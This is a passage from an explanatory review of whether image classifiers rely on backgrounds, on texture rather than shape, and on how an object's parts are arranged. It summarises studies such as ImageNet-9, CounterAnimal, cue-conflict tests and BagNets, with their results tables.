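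The gap depends on how quickly a network improves at recognising the object compared with the background. On ImageNet-9, accuracy on the mixed images rose faster than accuracy on backgrounds alone, which fits this account. The trend is loose, though. ResNet-50 had the smallest gap of the five networks but was not the most accurate, and EfficientNet-b0 had a gap twice as large despite having nearly the same ImageNet accuracy as ResNet-50.

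### New sites, pasted elephants and household clutter

Researchers had found similar failures before ImageNet-9, using less artificial pictures. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) used pictures from twenty camera traps, which are fixed cameras that biologists leave outdoors to photograph passing animals. Because each camera stays in place, its pictures share one background. The researchers trained models on pictures from a few locations and tested them on animals at others. The models performed poorly at the new locations, although object detectors performed better than classifiers.

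A drop in accuracy between camera sites is realistic, but it doesn't measure only reliance on the background, because the species may change too. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, attributed the collapse in accuracy in a new region to both changes. They proposed running a general animal detector first, then training a classifier for the region on a small set of labelled images. Researchers still use the 2018 pictures, and *WildIng* (2026) lists further difficulties in them, including poor light at night, motion blur, animals hidden behind plants and animals very close to the lens.

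*The Elephant in the Room* (2018) has a tighter design. The researchers pasted an object from one photograph into another and ran an object detector with the object at different positions. The object's pixels stayed the same, so any change in the result must have come from its surroundings or from what it covered. When the object was an elephant in a living room, the detector missed it at many positions. The pasted object could also change what the detector reported for other things in the room. This is evidence that detectors are sensitive to context too. But the elephant was out of place and also had sharp edges from the pasting, and the study had no counterpart to Mixed-Same to separate the two effects.

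Andrei Barbu and colleagues avoided pasting in ObjectNet, a test set of 50,000 photographs published in 2019. They paid people to photograph household objects at home against varied backgrounds, at odd angles and from unusual viewpoints. On the 113 categories that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, leading networks scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet.

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, pointed out that ObjectNet pictures also contain more objects. A network shown a banana on a crowded kitchen counter may name the toaster, which counts as an error even though the toaster is in the picture. He drew boxes around the labelled objects in 18,574 photographs and gave the networks only the contents of each box. Accuracy rose by 10 to 15 points compared with the original figures, and by 20 to 30 points when he ran both tests with his own code. Accuracy on bananas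 rose from 27% to 70%. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) used his boxes with a different family of networks and also found a solid improvement.

Cropping removes the background and competing objects and also makes the target larger, so the gain Borji found can't be attributed to any one of these changes. Even after cropping, the networks did far worse than on ImageNet. Unusual angles probably explain much of the remaining gap, and Borji also found that people struggle to recognise many of the pictures in the set.

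### CounterAnimal and CLIP

These early tests mostly concerned networks trained on fixed labels. Many current systems use image encoders trained on captioned pictures, the best known being OpenAI's CLIP. One encoder turns images into vectors and another does the same for text. Training pulls the vectors of a picture and its caption together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its vector with those of sentences such as "A photo of a vulture" and picks the closest.

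CLIP did well on many variants of ImageNet designed to be hard, but researchers had chosen those variants to expose weaknesses in networks trained on ImageNet. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) suspected that CLIP had weaknesses of its own. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, they collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a website for wildlife sightings, sorted them by background, and ran one CLIP model on them. For each species whose accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds, they kept the photographs with the highest-accuracy background as the "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background as the "hard" group. The dataset, CounterAnimal, has 45 species and about 13,100 photographs.

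The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, accuracy was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees. Other CLIP models, which were not used in the selection, also did worse on the hard groups.

| Model | Training data | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used for selection | LAION400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 |
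| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DFN2B | 85.0 | 70.6 | 14.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | DFN5B | 88.6 | 79.1 | 9.4 |
| ViT-B/16 with fixed labels | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L with fixed labels | ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

Larger CLIP models and models trained on carefully filtered collections such as DFN had smaller drops, while adding more unfiltered data did little to reduce them. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on pictures whose background colour usually matched the object's class. The resulting model was no more robust than a network fine-tuned with ordinary labels, even when each caption named both the object and the background colour.

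They concluded that networks trained on ImageNet are more robust to these background changes than CLIP is. The way they chose the photographs weakens that comparison, because a test built from one model's failures tends to favor models that fail differently. Wang and colleagues had made the same complaint about the ImageNet variants. *From What to How* (2025) instead measured how well a model separates true members of a class from pictures that contain only something associated with it. Many of its test cases came from the companion features that Neuhaus and colleagues had found in ImageNet, and on this test CLIP was more robust than linear classifiers.

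It is also unclear how much of the drop is due to the background. A vulture in the sky has its wings spread, while one in a tree usually has them folded, so the hard group may be harder to classify regardless of the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) argues more generally that lower accuracy on one group doesn't prove reliance on background, and that high accuracy doesn't prove that a model relied on the animal.

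Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues tested this in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025). They used a segmentation model, which outlines every object in a picture, to cut out the animals and place them on plain grey. For CLIP ViT-L/14, this shrank the drop from 15.0 points to 8.5. More than half of the drop therefore remained without any natural background, and it probably reflects differences in pose, visibility or image quality. For AlphaCLIP, a variant that receives the outline as an extra input, the drop fell only from 17.0 points to 15.2. This is weaker evidence because AlphaCLIP still receives the background as input.

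CounterAnimal confirms that CLIP models use backgrounds, but the main accuracy drops it reports overstate how much. Subtracting the 8.5 points from every row of the table would not reliably correct this, because a pose that lowers CLIP's accuracy may not lower another network's.

### Current encoders on ImageNet-9

In 2026, Kuhn, Serra and colleagues applied the older test in *LeVLJEPA* to three ViT encoders of the same size, trained on the same 92 million image-text pairs. One used CLIP's training method, and another used SigLIP's, which judges each image-caption pair separately. The third used their own method, also called LeVLJEPA, which learns to predict the caption's vector from the image and the image's vector from the caption, without mismatched pairs. The first row below is the ResNet-50 from 2020.

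| Encoder or network | Mixed-Same (%) | Mixed-Rand (%) | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 |
| CLIP method | 89.4 | 77.3 | 12.1 |
| SigLIP method | 89.4 | 78.4 | 11.1 |
| LeVLJEPA | 91.0 | 79.8 | 11.3 |

The newer encoders are much more accurate than ResNet-50 when the background fits but only slightly more accurate when it is random, so the gap between their two accuracies is about twice as large as ResNet-50's. Kuhn and colleagues count LeVLJEPA as the most robust to backgrounds. It has the highest accuracy on random backgrounds, but SigLIP has a marginally smaller gap. A network's gap can grow even when it makes fewer mistakes on both kinds of image, so the gap should always be read together with the two accuracies.

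*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) also found that DINOv2, a family of ViTs trained on a very large image collection without labels, had a larger background gap than standard CNNs and ViTs trained only on ImageNet. Broad pre-training alone does not seem to remove background reliance. The paper's own model finds the parts of the object in a first stage and hides everything else from the second, which reduced the gap to 2.4 points.

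Model size and training data still matter a good deal. Rubinstein and colleagues report 91.9% on Mixed-Rand for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, well above the encoders that Kuhn and colleagues trained. Cutting out the object first raised accuracy to 95.2%, but only when the correct label was used to help choose among the outlined regions. When the system had to choose by itself, accuracy fell to 88.6%, below the score for the whole image. The system was better at outlining regions than at choosing the right one, and its wrong choices lowered accuracy.

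*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) comes closest to the controlled comparison that CounterAnimal lacks. It uses 23,176 composites in which the bird, its position and its size stay fixed while the background changes. Moving birds off their usual type of background lowered accuracy in all 12 comparisons, across CLIP and SigLIP encoders. The study also measured how much each swap changed the originally predicted label's lead. For OpenAI's CLIP, a background of the other type changed it 1.67 times as much as a different background of the same type, and for SigLIP the ratio was 1.39. So swapping one forest for another changes the scores noticeably, and changing the type of scene changes them more. According to the study, pasting artefacts and variation between scenes limit what can be concluded about causes.

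### When context is good evidence

One objection to all these experiments is that backgrounds carry information, and a sensible observer would use it. Fish, for example, are more common in water. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) gives some evidence for this from ImageNet photographs with newly drawn boxes. Accuracy rose by about 10% when the crop around each object grew to take in as much of the surroundings as possible without touching another box. Part of the rise may have come from the wider crops leaving out objects whose boxes overlapped, which are probably harder to classify. This is still consistent with Borji's opposite result on ObjectNet, because his crops removed other objects along with the scene, while the wider crops added more of the scene without adding other objects.

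People use context too. In 1982, Irving Biederman and colleagues flashed line drawings of scenes for a fraction of a second and asked whether a named object had been at a marked spot. Observers did worse when the object floated without support, was the wrong size or didn't belong in that kind of scene. Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson argued in 1998 that much of this difference came from guessing rather than perception, because people are more willing to say they saw an object that suits the scene.

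In *Putting Visual Object Recognition in Context* (2020), Mengmi Zhang and colleagues changed one property of the surroundings at a time in natural photographs. Context helped people most when the object was small, and people were less accurate when the setting didn't suit the object. Backgrounds can therefore mislead people as well as classifiers. Xiao and colleagues think classifiers rely on backgrounds more than people do, since a person can recognise the object in most ImageNet pictures without help from the background. That is plausible, but they did not test people on their pasted images.

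Context causes errors when a classifier gives it too much weight, but a wrong answer on an unusual background doesn't prove that this happened. Suppose 100 photographs of bears on snow are so blurred that nobody can make out the animal, and 90 show polar bears while 10 show brown bears. The best strategy is to answer "polar bear" every time, which produces ten errors. Giving the same answer for a sharp picture of a brown bear would be an avoidable mistake, because the animal is clear enough to identify.

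The training table for ImageNet-9 helps distinguish these cases. When tested on random backgrounds, the network trained on Mixed-Rand got 71.5% right and the one trained on Mixed-Same got 51.4%. Both were trained on pasted pictures and tested on the same objects. So for at least a fifth of the images, the object's pixels held enough information for this kind of network to identify the class, but the network that had learned to rely on backgrounds got it wrong.

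Whether a classifier should rely on the background depends on where it will be used. If a biologist leaves her cameras at the same sites for years, a classifier can reasonably learn to associate the pond in one camera's view with the herons that feed there.

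## Do image classifiers prefer texture to shape?

An object's surface can mislead a classifier much as its background can. If elephant skin predicts the label "elephant" well enough in the training photographs, a network can lower its loss without detecting the animal's outline. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) set out to measure this reliance on texture in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. CNNs could still classify pictures with scrambled shapes, and they did badly on sketches, which keep an object's shape but lose its surface. These results conflicted with the view, held by many researchers at the time, that CNNs combine edges into parts and parts into whole objects.

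The best-known picture from the study shows a cat with an elephant's skin. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labeled it "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9%, and none of its top three labels was a cat.

### How the cue-conflict test works

The researchers collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck. They also collected 48 texture images, three per category. An animal texture is a patch of skin or fur, and a bottle texture is a photograph filled with bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the main comparison classified correctly.

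They then merged the two kinds of picture by style transfer. This method adjusts the pixels of a new image until a trained network responds to it in ways that match both sources. From the object photograph, it copies the feature values at each position, which preserves the layout. From the texture image, it copies only a table of sums:

G_jk = Σ_i f_ij f_ik

Here f_ij is the response of filter j at position i. Each entry measures how strongly two filters respond together across the whole image, but not where. As with average pooling, shuffling the positions would not change the sums.

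The result is a cue-conflict image, which has the shape of one class and the texture of another. The researchers made 1,280 images, five for each pairing of the 16 shape classes with the 16 texture classes. In 80 of them, the shape and texture come from the same class, so only the other 1,200 contain a conflict.

Ten people classified these images (the often-cited figure of 97 observers is the total across nine experiments). Each image appeared for a fraction of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise. The observer then had a second and a half to click one of 16 icons. Neutral instructions told observers there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the researchers mapped ImageNet's 1,000 labels onto the same 16 categories.

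If n_s answers match the shape and n_t match the texture, then

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

Answers that match neither the shape nor the texture are excluded. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Two more groups of ten people saw the same images with different instructions. The group told to go by shape answered almost exactly as the original group had. The group told to ignore shape and go by texture still had a substantial shape bias.

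### The role of training

To test whether the architecture caused the preference for texture, Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer predicted the label, but the overall shape mostly survived. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%.

The network trained on stylised pictures also did fairly well on ordinary photographs. Its top five answers included the correct label for 82.6% of them, compared with 92.9% for the standard network. The standard network scored only 16.4% on the stylised pictures. BagNets, which can use only small patches, did badly on the stylised pictures even after training on them, which suggests that the repainting had removed most of the useful local cues.

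In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) looked for causes of texture bias and for remedies more natural than training on paintings. They first trained networks on pictures with two conflicting labels. One set used Navon figures, in which many copies of a small letter form a large letter. A network needs the overall shape to recognise the large letter, but only local detail to recognise the small ones. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, so convolution doesn't prevent a network from learning shape.

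One cause of texture bias is random cropping, a routine step in training. To get more variety from each photograph, researchers usually cut out a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of the picture and stretch it to full size. A small crop from an elephant photograph may show part of the animal's side with no outline at all, but it is still labelled "elephant". When Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on the centre of each picture instead, its shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

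They also blurred the training pictures, distorted their colours and added noise, all of which make surface detail less reliable. The effects added up. The table gives percentages for ResNet-50, and each row includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Training | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | Neither | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7 | 48.4 | 39.9 | 19.5 | 76.6 |
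| With colour distortion, blur and noise | 20.1 | 35.5 | 44.4 | 36.1 | 75.9 |
| With crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1 | 30.7 | 40.2 | 48.7 | 73.5 |
| With more frequent distortions and longer training | 38.3 | 23.3 | 38.4 | 62.2 | 71.1 |

The network in the last row chose shape more often than texture without being trained on any paintings. The 5.5-point loss in accuracy suggests that texture helps to distinguish ImageNet's categories, many of which are dog breeds with similar outlines. The "neither" column also matters because the shape bias excludes about four in ten of the network's answers.

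Changing the architecture made less difference. Hermann and colleagues found a shape bias of 23.2% in a ResNet-50 and 20.2% in a version that used local attention instead of convolution. Changing the training objective had a moderate effect, but much of it seemed to come from the distortions researchers used with the new objective.

A network can also encode shape without using it much in its answer. Hermann and colleagues trained linear probes on the features of standard networks as they processed cue-conflict images. A probe on ResNet-50's last grid of features identified the shape category 66.2% of the time and the texture category 80.9% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. A probe on AlexNet's last convolutional layer did better on shape (77.9%) than on texture (65.6%). In ResNet-50, accuracy on shape fell after the network averaged its features over all positions, as one would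 expect if some of the information about shape lay in how the features were arranged.

### Is the test fair to both cues?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, think that the cue-conflict images push networks towards texture and people towards shape. Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the formerly white background, while the shape occupies only part of it. A CNN that averages evidence over positions will therefore receive more evidence for the texture. For example, the object might cover 15 of the 49 positions in the final grid. If each of those 15 adds one point for the shape's label, and all 49 add one point for the texture's label, the texture's label scores 49 and the shape's scores 15, although the network gives both cues the same weight wherever they occur.

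The original study contains some support for this objection. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues cut textures to the outline of an object and left the background white. The networks' texture bias was less pronounced on these pictures, but the researchers warned that the result was hard to interpret because the textures and outlines are not clearly distinct.

The textures also contain small shapes. A "clock texture" is a photograph of many clocks, each with a round edge and hands, so a network that answers "clock" may have recognised a small clock by its shape. Burgert and colleagues also object that the icons on the response screen showed the outlines of the categories, which may have encouraged people to match outlines.

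The images are also hard to recognise. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which 22 people were asked to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42% of the time. The human preference for shape may therefore be partly due to illegible textures, but that is probably not the whole explanation. If people had answered in proportion to how often they could name each cue, their shape bias would have been 78/(78 + 42), or 65%, well short of 95.9%.

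### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues tested what happens when one cue is missing, instead of putting cues in conflict. They took 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories and made four altered versions of each. They suppressed texture in one version with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour from another by converting it to greyscale. For the third, they cut the photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which disrupted the object's overall outline, or global shape. The fourth used a 6 by 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, which also broke up local shape, such as the contour of a wheel or an ear.

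Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph. They chose from an alphabetical list of names instead of icons and could click "not clear". The table gives accuracy on each altered version as a percentage of the same observer's or network's accuracy on the original photographs.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
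| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a modern CNN | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP's ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 keeps 80% of its accuracy when its texture is suppressed and only 28% when its local shape is disrupted by shuffling pieces of the image. Shuffling leaves the surface pattern inside each piece intact, so a network that recognised objects mainly by fine surface patterns should have kept much more of its accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that older CNNs rely mostly on local shape, and that the cue-conflict test made this look like a reliance on texture.

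The 80% and the 28% are not directly comparable because the filter removes much less of the texture than the shuffle removes of the shape. Burgert and colleagues measured this on 800 ImageNet pictures. At nearly the same settings, the filter left about 52% of the texture by their measures, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A stronger filter might have hurt the network's performance far more. Shuffling also creates straight edges between pieces, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to the object's shape. The researchers acknowledge both the incomplete suppression and the artificial edges.

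Comparisons within a column are safer, since every network receives the same altered pictures. Modern training more than doubled the share of accuracy that ResNet-50 kept after the 6 by 6 shuffle. The architecture was the same, so it can't be enough on its own to make the network fragile. However, modern training often includes distortions such as blanking out parts of a picture, which may prepare a network for shuffled pieces. Some recent CNNs remained fragile despite newer training methods. EfficientNet kept 24% of its accuracy and MobileNetV3 kept 22%.

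Results also depend on what the pictures show. Burgert and colleagues trained some ResNet-50s on medical images and others on aerial and satellite photographs. The medical networks depended more on colour, which often matters for a diagnosis, and the aerial ones depended more on texture. Fields and residential areas have no characteristic outline, so texture is a good cue for these labels and relying on it may not be a fault.

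### What the shape-bias ratio hides

Kim and colleagues object to measuring shape bias as a ratio. A network that gives the shape's label for 8% of the images and the texture's label for 2% has a shape bias of 80%. A network that gives the shape's label for 80% and the texture's label for 20% has the same shape bias, although the first network gives neither label for 90% of the images. A rise in shape bias can therefore mean that a network has become better at recognising shape, or only that it has become worse at recognising texture.

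They also object to counting only a few labels. If a network's top answer is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", a test that accepts "cat" but not "rabbit" records "cat", and this counts as recognising a cat's shape. When Kim and colleagues allowed all 1,000 labels, CNNs gave the shape's label for an average of only 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture's label for 21%.

Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, presents each cue separately. It has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass and iPod, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberry and cheetah, with 300 pictures in each. For the shape pictures, the researchers cut out the object, blurred its surface and drew its remaining contours in white on black. For the texture pictures, they cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them so that no outline remained.

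The measure uses the position of the correct label in the network's full ranking of 1,000 labels. If r_i is that position for picture i and there are N pictures of one kind, then

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ_i 1/r_i

Kim and colleagues compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training, five of which appear here. A correct label counts as 1 if the model ranks it first, 1/2 if second and 1/100 if hundredth. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of shape and texture sensitivity.

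| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet together | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| A modern recipe that mixes pictures ("C1") | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| MoCo v3, which learns to match altered copies of a picture | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Strong adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

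The standard network comes out evenly balanced between shape and texture, whereas it shows a strong texture bias on the cue-conflict test. The MoCo network has a higher shape preference than the C1 network but is much less sensitive to shape. Its shape preference rises mostly because it is less sensitive to texture.

Adversarial training provides the strongest argument against using the ratio alone. It trains a network on pictures with tiny changes calculated to make the network fail. On the cue-conflict images, it raises shape bias more than methods designed to teach shape. But on REFINED-BIAS, it doesn't make ResNet-50 more sensitive to shape overall, and the strongly trained version in the table is worse at both cues.

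Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reduced the precision of ResNet weights from 32 bits to as few as 2. ImageNet accuracy and both sensitivities fell, but the cue-conflict shape bias rose. A network can therefore look more human-like on this measure even as its performance declines.

Kim and colleagues also criticise the suppression test. They argue that it doesn't fully account for low-level texture cues and still depends on ratios, since it divides each network's accuracy by that network's own baseline. When they applied the test to their 32 networks, it did not consistently show more shape preference after training meant to increase that preference. This check assumes that such training works, so a mismatch could result from a problem with the training instead of the test.

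REFINED-BIAS has limits too. Its categories have either a distinctive outline, like an hourglass, or a distinctive surface, like a strawberry, but most objects have a bit of both. When Kim and colleagues tried less distinctive categories, training designed to teach shape no longer measurably raised shape preference. Each picture also contains only one cue, so the test measures how well a network can use shape or texture alone. The standard ResNet-50's even balance therefore doesn't mean that shape and texture contribute equally to its answers on ordinary photographs, which contain both.

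### Where current models stand

Networks trained on captions choose shape more often than the CNNs of 2018 did. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports a shape bias of about 60% for CLIP ViT-L/14 on the cue-conflict images. The researchers also gave vision-language models a list of the 16 categories and asked which best described each image. The models' shape biases ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%.

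Much of this probably comes from the image encoder. Eight of the VLMs used the same CLIP encoder, and their shape biases were all within about four percentage points of the encoder's own. But Gavrikov and colleagues also moved a VLM's shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72% by changing only the prompt, with little effect on accuracy. It was often easier to steer models towards texture than towards shape. These VLMs date from 2023 and 2024 and include GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, so the figures may not hold for VLMs from 2026.

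In *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) tested copies of one CLIP model, a ViT-B/16, saved at many points in its training. The model had a strong texture bias early in training, which declined as its accuracy rose. Coarse surface patterns may be the quickest way to start matching pictures with captions, and further progress may require more than that, but one model can't establish this.

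On REFINED-BIAS, both OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and DINOv2 have a statistically significant preference for shape. OpenCLIP's results on the cue-conflict images are inconsistent. In the suppression test, CLIP's ViT was close to people on all four alterations, while an ordinary ViT had results similar to those of the ResNet-50 with modern training, so attention alone doesn't seem to explain CLIP's results. Burgert and colleagues suggest that training with captions steers a model towards what a picture means and away from surface detail. But CLIP also trains on far more pictures than an ImageNet network, and the comparison can't separate the effect of captions from the effect of more data.

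*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) gives some evidence that language helps. On new cue-conflict images made from TinyImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, standard image encoders still mostly chose texture, but encoders trained with guidance from language chose shape markedly more often. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) found that generative models, which learn what images look like as well as how to label them, also lean more towards shape than traditional CNNs do. It found large differences between object categories, which an average hides.

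### Does a higher shape bias make a network more robust?

Geirhos and colleagues argued that relying on shape makes a classifier more robust to image distortions, because noise, rain or snow can easily disturb a surface pattern while the overall shape stays fairly stable. Their network trained on Stylized-ImageNet did better than the standard network on almost every distortion in their main tests, though it had seen none of them in training.

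The results on ImageNet-C, a set of 15 common kinds of image damage, are less clear. The standard ResNet-50 had an average error score of 76.7, where lower is better. The network trained only on stylised pictures, which had a shape bias of 81%, scored 77.3. It did better than the standard network on Gaussian noise (71.2 against 79.8) but worse on one type of blur (88.8 against 74.7). Training on stylised and ordinary pictures together gave the best average, 69.3. If shape bias itself produced robustness, the network trained only on stylised pictures should have done better than the standard one.

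*Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) tested this idea systematically and concluded that the higher shape bias is mostly a by-product. Stylised pictures help because they make the training data so varied that the network has to rely on cues that survive many changes, whether or not those cues involve shape. This fits the ImageNet-C scores, since the mixture of stylised and ordinary pictures is the most varied.

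*Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) found that, among networks trained with different image alterations, those with more shape bias were usually more robust to changes of style but less robust to noise. In the CLIP model that Hernández-Cámara and colleagues followed, however, texture bias and sensitivity to noise declined together. The relationship between shape bias and robustness to noise evidently depends on what caused the shape bias to change, so shape bias is a poor guide to how well a network will classify damaged images.

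Higher shape bias accompanies higher accuracy on ordinary photographs in some comparisons but not others. Hermann and colleagues found that among 16 architectures with the same training settings, those with higher accuracy on ImageNet tended to have a higher shape bias. But when they raised the shape bias of a single architecture by altering its training images, accuracy fell. Kim and colleagues found that accuracy rose with sensitivity to both shape and texture across their versions of ResNet-50, which suggests that a good classifier needs both.

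### What survives of the original claim

The titles of the two papers contradict each other more than their findings do. Burgert and colleagues (2025) reject the idea that CNNs are inherently biased towards texture. Geirhos and colleagues (2018) had already written that the bias was "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data", and their network with a shape bias of 81% was a CNN.

The two tests can also give opposite results for the same network, because cue conflict measures which cue has more influence when they compete, while suppression measures whether the network can do without one. Suppose that in an ordinary photograph of a cat, fur adds 5 points to the "cat" score and shape adds 4, and the network needs 3 points to label the image correctly. It would still recognise the cat after losing either cue, so a suppression test would find that it depends on neither. If the cat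 is given elephant skin, texture adds 5 points to "elephant" and shape adds 4 to "cat". The network would choose texture on every such image and have a shape bias of zero.

The difference between people and standard ImageNet-trained CNNs has held up in the newer tests, although it looks smaller. When texture was suppressed, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the standard ResNet-50 lost about 20%. Both saw the same filtered pictures, so the filter's weakness can't explain the difference. On REFINED-BIAS, people recognised 99% of the shape pictures and 87% of the texture pictures, while CNNs averaged 46% and 63%. People had an easier task because they chose from a much shorter list of labels, but they did better on shape than on texture, while the networks did the reverse.

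The idea that these networks ignore shape has not held up. The standard ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy when the 6 by 6 shuffle broke up local contours, so it clearly used more than fine surface patterns. But it lost only 17% when the picture was cut into nine pieces and shuffled, which could put an animal's head below its feet. Much of the shape it relies on seems to lie within pieces of that size.

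## Do image classifiers register how an object's parts are arranged?

A network can use the local shape of an ear or a wheel to detect which parts a picture contains, but not how they are arranged. On a bicycle, the saddle sits above the frame, with a wheel at each end. In ordinary photographs, a wheel, a chain and a saddle nearly always appear in the usual arrangement, so a network can classify the picture as a bicycle by detecting the parts alone.

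### A network that cannot use arrangement

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) tested how well a classifier can perform without using the arrangement of an object's parts. It introduced BagNets, the networks in which fingers were evidence for "tench". A BagNet is a ResNet-50 with many of its 3 by 3 filters, which combine neighbouring positions, replaced by 1 by 1 filters, which do not. Each vector in the final grid therefore depends on only one small square of the image, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide depending on the version. Average pooling and a linear classifier then turn these vectors into label scores, as in other CNNs.

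Some image classifiers compute a vector for each small patch of a picture separately, then add up the patches' class scores. Unlike the vectors in an ordinary CNN, these can't carry information about distant parts of the picture, so moving the patches around would not change the total scores. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five loose wheels would score higher for "bike" in such a network than a photograph of a bicycle. If a wheel adds 4 points, a frame 2 and a saddle 1, the bicycle gets 11 points and the five wheels get 20.

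With 33-pixel patches, each covering about 2% of the image, the network's top five labels included the correct one for 87.6% of the ImageNet test images. With 17-pixel patches, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as for AlexNet. The standard ResNet-50 reaches 92.9%.

These results show that a network can do well on ImageNet without relating parts that lie more than 33 pixels apart, so high accuracy on ImageNet is not evidence that a network registers how parts are arranged. Ordinary networks may still use arrangement, since two networks can reach the same answers in different ways. The five-point gap between BagNet-33 and ResNet-50 could come from ResNet-50 using the arrangement of parts, or just from parts too large to fit in a patch. A 33-pixel patch can also capture some arrangement, such as an eye next to a beak.

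Brendel and Bethge tested whether ordinary networks behave like BagNets. In a BagNet, hiding several well-separated patches at once lowers a label's score by exactly the sum of the drops from hiding each one alone. The researchers hid about a quarter of each picture in separate patches and compared the combined drop with that sum. In VGG-16, an older CNN, parts more than about 30 pixels apart hardly interacted. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions, so they were less like BagNets.

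VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% on scrambled versions of photographs, although people found many of the scrambled pictures hard to recognise. The scrambling method preserves the same filter statistics that style transfer copies from a texture image. The method doesn't work for ResNets, for reasons that were unclear at the time.

### Scrambled silhouettes and mismatched halves

Psychologists had already compared people and networks on simpler pictures. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested AlexNet and VGG-19 on outline drawings of 40 objects that people named easily. Neither network's first answer was right for any drawing. VGG-19 often answered "envelope", perhaps because an envelope is also white with thin black lines.

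Filled-in shapes gave a different result. VGG-19 had the correct label in its top five for 20 of 40 black silhouettes, but for only three when the researchers reduced the same silhouettes to outlines, although the contours had not changed. In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) had also found that networks trained on photographs respond to fine variations in shape and can account for many human judgements about it. The networks clearly used contours in some way, but it was unclear whether they used the whole contour or only stretches of it.

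Baker and colleagues took six silhouettes that VGG-19 classified correctly: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. In one version, they rearranged the parts while keeping most of the local edges. In another, they kept the overall shape but made its edge sawtoothed.

| Change to the silhouette | VGG-19, correct label in top five | People, after one second | People, with unlimited time |
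|---|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23% | 37% |
| Sawtooth edge | 0 of 6 | 92% | 97% |

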